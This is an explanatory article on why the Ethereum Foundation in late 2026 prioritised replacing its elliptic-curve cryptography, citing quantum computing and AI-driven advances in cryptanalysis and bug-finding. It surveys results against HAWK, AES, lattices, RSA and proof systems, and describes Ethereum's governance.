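# Why the Ethereum Foundation treats AI as a more urgent threat to its cryptography than quantum computing

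## The announcement and the cryptography it concerns

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of accounts and payments that thousands of computers around the world keep synchronized without a central operator. Its currency, ether, belongs to whoever can produce the right digital signature, so the network depends on nobody being able to forge one. On 23 November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of the research behind the network, announced that replacing the vulnerable parts of Ethereum's cryptography had become its highest priority. Kev Wedderburn, a researcher at the Foundation, explained why in a blog post titled "PQAI #0: Preparing Ethereum for a post-quantum, post-AI world". PQAI, short for "post-quantum, post-AI", is the Foundation's name for the whole upgrade.

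The post-quantum half of that label refers to a threat cryptographers have known about since 1994. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that computes with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, would break signatures of the kind Ethereum uses. The Foundation already had a team working on the problem. It states on its website *Post-Quantum Ethereum* that it does not believe such a machine is imminent, but that it is starting early because changing a global, decentralised protocol takes years of coordination, engineering and formal verification (machine-checked proof that a design meets its specification).

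The argument about AI was newer. AI systems had become skilled at finding flaws in software, which threatens any network built on it, and had begun to advance mathematics quickly, which threatens any cryptography that depends on a problem staying unsolved. The Foundation said that together these developments made the replacement more urgent than quantum computers alone had. EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026), published ten days earlier, describes a proposal called pqai27, in which the group Ethlabs had already made the same two points and asked developers to make the work their main security priority for 2027.

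The Foundation wants to remove elliptic-curve cryptography, which a quantum computer would break, from the votes that keep the network in agreement, users' wallets, and the data that other networks post to Ethereum. Hash-based cryptography would replace it in all three, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The Foundation also doubled its protocol security team and reported a first test network for the new voting design. It conceded that the upgrade would be harder than the Merge, the 2022 change that had been Ethereum's most ambitious.

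A day later, on 24 November, Foundation researchers published a second post comparing five candidate hash functions. They picked Keccak-256, which Ethereum already uses for addresses and for its record of accounts. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, calls this a recommendation, which is accurate because the Foundation has no power to order the change.

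The Foundation found the case for doing this work stronger if AI is a worry too than if quantum computers are the only one. That is slightly different from saying that AI is a more urgent threat than quantum computing, because someone can accept it and still think a quantum computer will break the cryptography first. Ranking the two threats would require good dates for both, which nobody has.

The short version also leaves out that only half of the AI argument is about cryptography. The other half is that an AI system could find bugs in the software that runs Ethereum. Replacing elliptic curves with hashes wouldn't fix those bugs, and it would add a lot of new code that could contain more. The larger security team is meant to address this second risk.

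Still, the tone had changed. Earlier in 2026, the page *A more secure Ethereum* on the official Ethereum website described post-quantum preparation as under way "years ahead of any credible quantum threat". Another page on the site, *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, stated that users' funds were currently safe and gave 2029 as the target for full protection. Both pages presented replacing the cryptography as work that would be finished well before it was needed.

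### What the cryptography has to do

A hash function turns data of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length, which is 256 bits for Keccak-256. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from its fingerprint.

A blockchain is a database with many copies. Ethereum's copies are stored on nodes, which Fortune (2022) describes as computers running software to verify blocks and the transactions inside them. Each block is a batch of transactions and includes the hash of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old block breaks the link to every later one, and the other nodes detect the change.

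Validators decide which block comes next. To become one, a person deposits at least 32 ether (about $46,000 at early December 2026 prices) and runs the software. Every 12 seconds, the protocol picks one validator at random to propose a block, and other validators vote on it. Nodes treat a stretch of the chain as final once validators holding two thirds of all the deposited ether have voted for it. A validator who signs two contradictory votes loses part of the deposit. There are roughly one million validators, according to The Defiant.

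Users and validators both sign with a pair of keys. The private key is a secret random number, *k*, up to 78 digits long. The public key comes from it by a calculation on an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points together with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone agrees on a starting point *G*. The user's software adds *G* to itself *k* times and publishes the result:

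*Q* = *kG*

With repeated doubling, this takes at most a few hundred additions. Recovering *k* from *Q* and *G* is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. For a well-chosen curve of this size, the best published method on ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years.

To sign a message, the software combines the private key with the hash of the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed. But the check can't reveal who made the signature, so if a stranger works out the private key, every node on the network will accept the stranger's signatures as the owner's.

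Ethereum itself can handle only a modest number of transactions, so a lot of activity has moved to rollups, which are separate networks that process transactions and post their data to Ethereum in large temporary packets called "blobs". Outsiders can use this data to check what a rollup has done and to rebuild its accounts if its operator disappears.

### The three parts to be replaced

| Part | Who or what relies on it | What it does | What a forger could do if it failed |
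|---|---|---|---|
| BLS signatures | Validators | Sign blocks and votes; many signatures merge into one of 96 bytes | Vote in other validators' names, push through a false history, or make honest validators look like cheats and cost them their deposits |
| ECDSA signatures | Users' accounts | Authorise transactions | Send funds out of other people's accounts |
| KZG commitments | Rollup data | Tie a whole blob to a 48-byte fingerprint, against which nodes can check small pieces | Pass off false data as the real contents of a blob, so that outsiders could no longer trust what they check or rebuild |

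ECDSA does little more than the general account of signatures above describes. An Ethereum address is a shortened hash of the public key, and the key only becomes visible when the account sends its first transaction. An account that has received ether but never spent any therefore has some protection, because an attacker can see only the hash. Most accounts in regular use, however, exposed their keys long ago.

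In *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* (2024), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that Ethereum could recover from mass theft if thieves suddenly turned out to have quantum computers. It would use a hard fork, a change of rules that every node must adopt by a set time. Users would have to download new wallet software, but few would lose their money. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a later post on the same research forum, is more cautious. It calls forgery "at least partially remediable" by forks and new keys, but lists several problems: ambiguity, difficulty with attribution, and the damage done by rolling back transactions. That caution seems right to me, because a forged signature looks the same as a real one, so whoever decides which thefts to reverse must rely on something other than the signatures.

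BLS signatures do the same job for validators, with one extra property that Ethereum leans on heavily. A validator with private key *k* signs a vote *m* by turning the vote into a point on the curve, *H*(*m*), and multiplying it by *k*. If thousands of validators sign the same vote, anyone can simply add the signatures up:

*k*₁*H*(*m*) + *k*₂*H*(*m*) + … = (*k*₁ + *k*₂ + …)*H*(*m*)

Ethereum validators' current signatures can be added together. The sum is a valid signature for the sum of their public keys and is no longer than a single signature. With a million validators each voting once every 32 blocks, about 31,000 votes arrive per block, and their separate signatures would take up 3 megabytes every 12 seconds. Hash-based signatures can't be added this way, which is why much of the planned upgrade concerns ways to combine them into something smaller.

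Unlike a signature, a KZG commitment is a point computed from the data in a blob. The software treats the blob's 4,096 numbers as a description of a polynomial *p* and publishes the point *p*(*s*)*G*, where *s* is a secret number. It can do this without knowing *s* because a public list contains *G* multiplied by each power of *s* that the calculation needs. More than 140,000 contributions went into that list in 2023. Each contributor mixed in a random number and was supposed to delete it, so *s* stays unknown as long as at least one of them did. But the list is public and permanent, so anyone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem on this curve could recover *s* once and then produce false proofs for any blob until Ethereum changed the system.

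### Why one breakthrough would reach all three

All three parts depend on it being infeasible to compute *k* from *Q*. Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, makes that computation fast on a quantum computer. It works on the function *aG* + *bQ*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Because *Q* is *kG*, the function repeats at regular intervals as *a* and *b* change, and the spacing of the repeats reveals *k*. An ordinary computer would have to try an astronomical number of values before finding a repeat. A quantum computer can act on a superposition of all the values, then use an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to extract the spacing. The work grows only as a modest power of the key's length, so longer keys would add very little protection. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to carry out the attack.

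A better algorithm for ordinary computers would need no new hardware. Nobody has proved that the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm is hard to compute. People trust it because many capable mathematicians have attacked it for four decades and made little progress on well-chosen curves. That record is decent evidence of what human mathematicians can do in the time they have, but weaker evidence of what AI systems can do. Someone who found a better algorithm could also keep it secret, whereas a large quantum computer would be harder to hide because building one is a big engineering project.

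Partial advances like this have happened before. BLS signatures and KZG commitments both use BLS12-381, one of a family of "pairing-friendly" curves whose extra structure makes their checks possible. That structure also gives attackers a second route, because it lets them convert the problem into a related one, the discrete logarithm in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster method for solving that related problem, and cryptographers lowered their estimate of the work needed to break BN254, an older curve in the family, from about 2¹²⁸ steps to around 2¹⁰⁰. The result didn't affect ECDSA, which uses a curve outside the family.

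The worry became much less hypothetical within two weeks of the Foundation's announcement. On 2 December, three US agencies said that American AI companies had reported findings that affected some cryptography already in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name the weakened schemes.

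On 6 December the Foundation warned that BN254 should count as insecure and advised users of Tornado Cash, an application that hides the link between a deposit and its later withdrawal, to take their money out over the coming weeks. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation described the system as vulnerable to today's computers but said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. BN254 supports SNARKs, short proofs that a long computation was done correctly, which applications on Ethereum use for privacy and scaling. It belongs to none of the three rows in the table, but BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Quantum Defense* (2026) had listed SNARKs as a fourth vulnerable item, next to ECDSA, BLS and KZG.

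Buterin went further than the Foundation the same day. *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe* (Halvorsen, 2026) quotes him as placing BLS12-381, the validators' curve, "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". This doesn't directly contradict the Foundation's reassurance, which was about the present, while Buterin was talking about how much margin remains. But his evidence was thin, since he cited unverified rumours and the people who know the details are not sharing them. Nine Bitcoin developers had said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack and held no private information. The BN254 warning is firm enough to act on, but the warning about BLS12-381 so far rests on one well-placed person's judgement.

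### Who decides

The Foundation can't put any of this into effect alone. Ethereum's rules exist in the software that nodes run, and several independent teams write competing versions of it, called clients. Researchers propose a change, and the client teams and other developers debate it on regular public calls. There is no formal vote, and the change ships if the client teams agree to build it.

Foundation researchers take part in those calls but can't decide their outcome. Blockworks' *Dencun and Pralectra* describes a call about the plans for 2024 that ended with no clear consensus on what to do first. Some developers wanted to concentrate on Verkle trees, a new way to store Ethereum's record of accounts. Guillaume Ballet of the Foundation supported them, warning that no fork is ever really small. Verkle trees would have replaced a structure built on plain hashes with one built on elliptic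 curves, which is the opposite of what the Foundation is asking for today.

Developers set upgrade dates through the same process. On a call in August 2022, after years of delays, they set a tentative week for the Merge (Locke, 2022, *Ethereum developers suggest ‘merge’ on track for September 15*). Once a date is firm, the client teams release new versions, and everyone who runs a node has to install one in time. For example, *Finalized no. 27* (Ryan, 2021) announced on the Foundation's blog that the London upgrade had a scheduled block, that the software was out, and that all validators must upgrade.

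Node operators can refuse a hard fork. In 2016 a minority rejected one that reversed a large theft. They kept running the old rules, which created Ethereum Classic, a separate network that still exists. A split over signatures would be messier, because the side that kept the old rules would also keep the old cryptography. Node operators don't face that choice yet. Basis Desk listed the November plan as "Proposed", and the Foundation's long-range roadmap is still officially a draft.

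## How AI has advanced attacks on cryptography

When the Foundation made its announcement, no AI laboratory had published an attack on the elliptic curves that Ethereum uses. The concern about AI was based on results against other systems, most of them less than four months old, and on a guess about what such results would lead to.

Cryptographers measure an attack by the number of steps it takes, written as a power of two. A scheme that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break has 128 bits of security, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. The imaginary machine from the last section, which would need ten trillion years to break a scheme with 128 bits of security, would break one with 100 bits in 40,000 years, 80 bits in two weeks and 60 bits in roughly a second. An attack can therefore remove dozens of bits and still leave a scheme far from practical to break.

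### Anthropic's results of July 2026

The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026. Its researchers had already used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find programming mistakes in cryptographic software. This time they looked for flaws in the algorithms themselves, which would remain even if the code were perfect.

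The main target was HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. It was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that NIST advanced to the third round in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mythos found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

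Ivezic (2026) reports in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* that the attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-512, one of the two sizes proposed for real use, from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is about four trillion times less work, but the imaginary machine would still need ten million years. Anthropic described the effect as halving HAWK's effective key size, meaning that keys would have to be twice as long to give the security its designers intended, although the exponent fell by less than a third.

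The researchers could demonstrate the full attack only on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a target. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and Ivezic writes that the model recovered working signing keys for two test cases in a few hours on a single server.

HAWK was not being relied on to protect anything, and Leiden University (2026), where one of its designers, Léo Ducas, is a professor, described it as experimental. Doubling the keys would have removed much of the scheme's appeal, and its team withdrew it from the competition, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026). The withdrawal is useful evidence for the attack because HAWK's designers had every reason to look for a mistake in it, whereas Anthropic sells AI models and has an interest in impressive results. The attack didn't carry over to the other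 candidates or to lattice cryptography in general.

Human cryptographers have done more damage than this to a NIST candidate. In 2022 two of them broke SIKE, another post-quantum scheme, so thoroughly that a laptop could recover a key in an hour. The HAWK attack was new in how little expertise it required. The person running the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second copy found a way to make it work.

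The other main result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, again at a cost of about $100,000. The attacker would still need the key's owner to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, far more data than exists in the world.

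That figure leaves out most of the human work. The model developed the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key. When an attack needs too much computation to run, researchers have to check it by reading the argument, and Anthropic expects this to become a bottleneck as models produce more results.

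The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote the next day on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that he thought the two results were very different in quality. He added that specialists in the two areas might disagree.

Anthropic also described several smaller results, without giving their costs:

| System | What it is | Version attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | Cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | From 2⁸⁶ steps to under an hour on a desktop computer |
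| Serpent-128 | Cipher | 6 of 32 rounds | From more than 2⁹⁰ decryptions to a practical attack |
| Salsa20 | Cipher | Not specified | Less than 10 times faster |
| Poseidon | Hash function designed for SNARKs | Not specified | Less than 10 times faster |
| SHA-1 | Older hash function, already unsafe for signatures | Not specified | Less than 10 times faster |

The attacks on LEA and Serpent are large improvements, but they work only on weakened versions of the ciphers. The hash results matter more for Ethereum because the Foundation wants to depend on hashes for nearly everything. A tenfold speed-up removes a little over three bits of security, which is negligible for a function with a comfortable margin. Until August, the Foundation had planned to use the hash function Poseidon. Ivezic calls the result on Poseidon mildly reassuring, because the same research effort did serious damage to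 HAWK.

These results are only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic called the experiments preliminary and said it hoped to improve on them. It reported no result for Keccak-256, which could mean that the model tried and failed or that nobody asked it to try. Anthropic also noted that a year earlier language models couldn't attack even the most basic ciphers, so a modest result from July is a poor guide to what a model could do by December.

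### Isogenies and short RSA keys

In August Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, cited the HAWK attack alongside a result affecting SQIsign, another post-quantum signature scheme. SQIsign's security depends on the difficulty of finding an isogeny between two given elliptic curves. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that preserves the rule for adding points. Ethereum's signatures rely on a different elliptic curve problem, the discrete logarithm, so progress on finding isogenies doesn't threaten them.

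The mathematician Benjamin Wesolowski found a faster way to solve the isogeny problem. If *p* is the prime number that sets the size of the system, the best earlier method took about *p*^(1/2) steps and his takes

*p*^(1/3 + o(1))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *p* grows. If *p* has 256 bits and the o(1) is ignored, the work falls from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁸⁵. But ignoring it isn't safe, because at the sizes people actually use it could conceal a very large overhead. The method also needs about as much memory as time, and 2⁸⁵ entries would not fit in all the computers in the world. Wesolowski's analysis depends on an unproved assumption as well, and he left open what the result means for real key sizes.

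Ivezic credits the result to Wesolowski, attributes none of it to AI, and warns against treating it as the same kind of event as the HAWK attack. The result shows that young algebraic schemes can lose security suddenly, as the break of SIKE had already shown, but it isn't evidence about AI without some sign that a model contributed.

AI helped find two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA that Google DeepMind announced in early November. RSA is the oldest public-key system still in wide use, and it depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents, guided by human experts, found both within weeks. One lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Digg doesn't give a cost or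 a figure for the improvement.

These findings are more relevant to real systems than the HAWK attack, because some old equipment still uses 1024-bit keys. But NIST had already stopped allowing these keys for new signatures after 2013, and researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number without AI in 2020. None of the three parts of Ethereum that the Foundation wants to replace uses RSA.

### The Riemann hypothesis

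The Foundation's post of 23 November also cites a result from outside cryptography, the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis earlier that month. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. It is a statement about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and those zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) is a standard smooth estimate of that number, then the hypothesis amounts to saying that for some constant *C* and all large *x*

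|π(*x*) − Li(*x*)| ≤ *C* √*x* log *x*

In other words, the estimate is never off by much. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and Li(*x*) is off by only about 38,000.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't endanger RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, even though RSA keys come from primes and elliptic-curve cryptography does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime. Attackers never needed the proof. Mathematicians had already checked the first ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, and algorithm designers had long assumed the hypothesis wherever it was useful. An attack that worked only if the hypothesis was true would have worked just as well the year before. With the proof, the attacker would have known why the attack worked, but it wouldn't have been any faster.

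Elliptic curves even have a Riemann hypothesis of their own, which Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s. It says that if a curve uses arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime *p*, its number of points *N* satisfies

|*N* − (*p* + 1)| ≤ 2√*p*

Cryptographers use Hasse's theorem when they choose curves. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, half a century after Hasse's proof, and nobody has found a way to use the theorem to recover private keys quickly.

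So the proof matters to the Foundation only as evidence of what AI can do. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted good mathematicians for 167 years, about four times as long as elliptic curves have, before AI helped prove it. Other AI results had come first. In July, Anthropic had already listed several Erdős problems that Google's Gemini solved and the Jacobian conjecture, which one of Anthropic's own models settled.

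This evidence has a gap. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis was true, so there was probably a proof to find, but a fast way to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm on ordinary computers may not exist. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that a method that only adds and compares points needs about 2¹²⁸ steps on a curve of the size Ethereum uses for accounts. A faster method would have to exploit some special feature of the curve, and nobody knows whether a suitable one exists.

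The HAWK attack is less famous but more informative about this risk. There too, nobody knew whether a better attack existed, and specialists had looked for two years without finding one. Elliptic curves have had about twenty times as much scrutiny, so an undiscovered weakness of that size is less likely, though researchers have only recently begun using AI to look for one.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

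A week after the Foundation's announcement, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. These concerned a more important part of the field than HAWK did. Lattices are the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards that much of the internet is adopting to replace its current methods of agreeing on secret keys and signing messages. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the results and that Anthropic released computer-checked proofs. Three of the papers support the security of certain lattice systems, and one describes a new attack.

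The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose extra regularity keeps keys short. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, while earlier methods took exponential time. In a textbook example, an exponential method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and a quasi-polynomial one takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. These formulas illustrate the difference and are not the costs of the actual attack.

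| Size *n* | Exponential | Quasi-polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰ steps |
| 2,048 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2¹²¹ steps |

Doubling the key size adds 1,024 bits of security against the exponential method but only 21 against the other method. If an attack of the second kind became efficient, designers could no longer fix the problem by making keys slightly longer.

The attack is far from efficient at present. Before publishing, Anthropic gave the work to a panel of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel concluded that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in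 its standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026).

Anthropic agreed that the findings had no practical consequences for today's systems, but also said they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. This is compatible with what NIST said, because NIST was judging whether its standards are safe to use now, while Anthropic was commenting on how confident it is that they will be safe decades from now. The publicity nonetheless annoyed some security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers are still years away.

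Drake discussed the attack on 2 December. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) described the research as unverified, although Anthropic had released the papers and their machine-checked proofs two days before. Drake accepted that the attack isn't practical today, but he was concerned because later work tends to make an attack more efficient than its first version. He also thought NIST might have chosen different schemes if the result had come out earlier.

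Drake then ranked AI's likely targets, putting RSA first, followed by discrete logarithms in finite fields and on elliptic curves. This is one informed person's forecast, and most of the published damage up to then had been to lattices. But the forecast fits the Foundation's decision to prefer hashes to lattices, because lattices have the kind of algebraic structure he considers vulnerable.

The lattice attack also makes it harder to rank AI and quantum computers as separate threats, because an AI system found the attack but only a quantum computer could run it. Progress in AI can therefore make a future quantum computer more dangerous, including to some of the schemes meant to resist it.

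### The discoveries that remain unpublished

The US warning of 2 December instead concerned weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the two other agencies behind it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA used stronger language on its own, according to *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Herald. It urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

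The NSA's guidance is weak evidence about which systems are vulnerable. It lists methods that operators should find and remove, including some that protect websites and some that cryptocurrencies use. But as Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA doesn't currently approve any of those methods for national security systems, and it didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet, which it would hardly do if it believed RSA was insecure at every key size, though this doesn't tell us how safe shorter keys are.

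The day after the warning, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was about a new and valid discovery concerning algorithms in current use, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Many people had at first assumed that the warning was about the lattice papers, but Whitehouse said the discovery concerned other algorithms. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

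He didn't expect criminals to be able to use the attack, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. That suggests the attack is expensive or hard to reproduce, at least for now. This is less reassuring for Ethereum's users than for bank customers, since a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment but Ethereum would need a hard fork to do so. The NCSC backed the American advisory but did not change its own deadlines.

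Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. According to Anthropic, they had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have also restricted access to the research and now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

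It is hard to doubt that the discoveries exist, because two rival companies and two governments have confirmed them. Their own migration plans are probably the best public evidence of how seriously they take the findings, since a hurried migration is expensive. But none of the four has said which systems are affected or by how much, which is what Ethereum's developers most need to know.

The most specific rumour is that an attack reduces the security of 256-bit elliptic curves from 128 bits to 85. Linford (2026) reports it as a rumour in *Encryption's next era arrives early as AI finds old flaws*. The imaginary machine would break 85 bits of security in a little over a year. Drake estimates that no government could break 100 bits but that one might be able to break 80, so 85 would be uncomfortably close to what a government could break. Ethereum accounts use a 256-bit curve called secp256k1,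 but Linford's version of the rumour doesn't specifically mention it.

Some software makers have acted as if they were worried about curves of this size. Google replaced a signing key for its Chrome browser on 21 November, eleven days before the American warning. It also plans for Chrome to stop trusting website certificate authorities that use P-256, a standard 256-bit curve, from March 2027. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, changed the default in their development version to P-384, a larger curve that would keep 128 bits of security under the rumoured attack. These moves would be consistent with the rumour, but cautious engineers with no inside knowledge could also have made them after reading the NSA's guidance. The exception is Google's key replacement, which happened before the guidance came out.

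The rumoured number may come from someone confusing the attack with Wesolowski's isogeny result, which concerns a different problem. The best published attack on a good n-bit curve takes about 2^(n/2) operations. The rumoured one takes about 2^(n/3), which is 2^85 for a 256-bit curve and 2^128 for a 384-bit one. Wesolowski's result also replaces a half with a third, but nothing public connects it to the rumoured attack.

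*OpenAI, Anthropic and six other firms back faster encryption upgrades* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of reporting by the Financial Times and The Decoder, instead discusses RSA-2048 in connection with the companies' private findings. The Foundation's warning on 6 December about BN254, the curve Tornado Cash uses, makes a weakness in some elliptic curves more plausible. But the Foundation said at the same time that ordinary wallets were safe, which would be hard to reconcile with a practical attack on every 256-bit curve.

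### The record by family

| Family | Results so far | AI's part | Anything in use broken? | Where Ethereum relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattices | HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸; new quantum attack on some structured lattices | Claude models found both | No. HAWK was never in use, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA stand | None of the three parts due for replacement |
| Isogenies | Main term of the attack cost fell from *p*^(1/2) to *p*^(1/3), with a possibly large overhead | None reported | No | None of the three parts |
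| RSA | Two weaknesses at 1024 bits | Google DeepMind's agents found them with expert guidance | Legacy keys weakened; no published break of longer keys | None of the three parts |
| Elliptic curves | No published AI attack; the Foundation regards BN254 as insecure; unconfirmed rumour about 256-bit curves | Unknown, since Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the systems their models weakened | BN254, according to the Foundation | Validators' votes, users' accounts and rollup data; BN254 in some applications |
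| Hashes | Less than tenfold gains on Poseidon and SHA-1; none reported on Keccak-256 | Claude Mythos Preview found the gains | Nothing newly broken | Addresses and the record of accounts today; nearly everything under the Foundation's plan |

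## AI-found software flaws and the doubled security team

Cryptography can fail even when nobody breaks its mathematics, because programmers make mistakes when they turn the mathematics into software. The Foundation's second worry about AI is that it makes those mistakes much easier to find.

There was good evidence for this by the start of 2026. OpenSSL is a library that much of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic, and experts had been examining it for more than 25 years. On 27 January its developers announced twelve previously unknown flaws, all discovered by the security company AISLE's AI system. AISLE, quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026), says the system also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with official 2025 identifiers.

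### Assumptions, specifications and code

A cryptographic system depends on an assumption that some problem is hard, a specification of what the software should do, and an implementation, which is the code itself. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

HAWK, the signature scheme that Anthropic's model weakened, is an example of a broken assumption, which perfect code wouldn't have fixed. The mistaken assumption did no harm because nobody relied on HAWK yet.

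A calendar program would have a wrong specification if its written rules said that every fourth year is a leap year. A programmer who followed them exactly would produce a calendar with a 29 February 2100, a date that won't exist. Testing the program against its specification would not reveal the error.

In July 2025, the developers of one Ethereum client introduced an implementation error when they added code for reading points on the curve BN254. The code should have rejected coordinates outside the permitted range, but it silently converted them into permitted ones. Bhargava Shastry, a security researcher at the Foundation, says in *Trust No Single Witness*, a set of slides about his work, that an overnight test caught the error about 12 hours later. The developers fixed it within two days, before it reached any release.

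### Flaws in proof systems

Software errors matter especially for the planned upgrade because Ethereum would rely on SNARKs to compress validators' votes. A node that accepts a SNARK doesn't repeat the computation behind it, so if a flaw lets someone prove a false statement, every node will accept that statement as true.

One common flaw is in how these proofs get their randomness. Many proof systems began as exchanges in which the prover commits to some values and the verifier then asks random questions about them. Lying is hard because the questions come after the commitment. A blockchain has nobody to ask the questions, so the software uses the Fiat-Shamir transform, which derives them from a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far. If a programmer leaves a value out of the hash, a dishonest prover can choose that value after seeing the questions.

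In March 2026 the security firm OtterSec reported finding this omission in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64 (*Unfaithful Claims*, 2026). The flaw let a prover "prove" impossible statements, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Each fix took only a line or two of code. Four teams made it within a week, while the other two took months.

Six teams made the same mistake partly because academic papers usually describe the conversation and leave programmers to work out what belongs in the hash. Modern systems are also built from modules, and whoever writes one module can assume that another handles the problem. Hashing takes time, so developers are under pressure to leave things out of the hash. Ordinary tests don't help much because they use an honest prover. OtterSec concluded that finding such errors requires thorough manual analysis.

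That conclusion was out of date within about three months. Axiom, which develops a proof system called OpenVM, built an AI auditor to check its own code, then tried it on the system that secures Starknet, a rollup holding roughly $400 million of users' assets. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports that the auditor found the same kind of omission from a general prompt with no hint about where to look. The auditor then confirmed the flaw by producing a false proof that the real verifiers accepted.

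Axiom reported the flaw on 5 June to StarkWare, Starknet's developer, which soon deployed a fix. No user's money was at risk, because only an authorised prover can submit proofs to Starknet. The auditor had some help, since Axiom had given it a database of past flaws and false alarms, and OtterSec's description of the mistake was already public.

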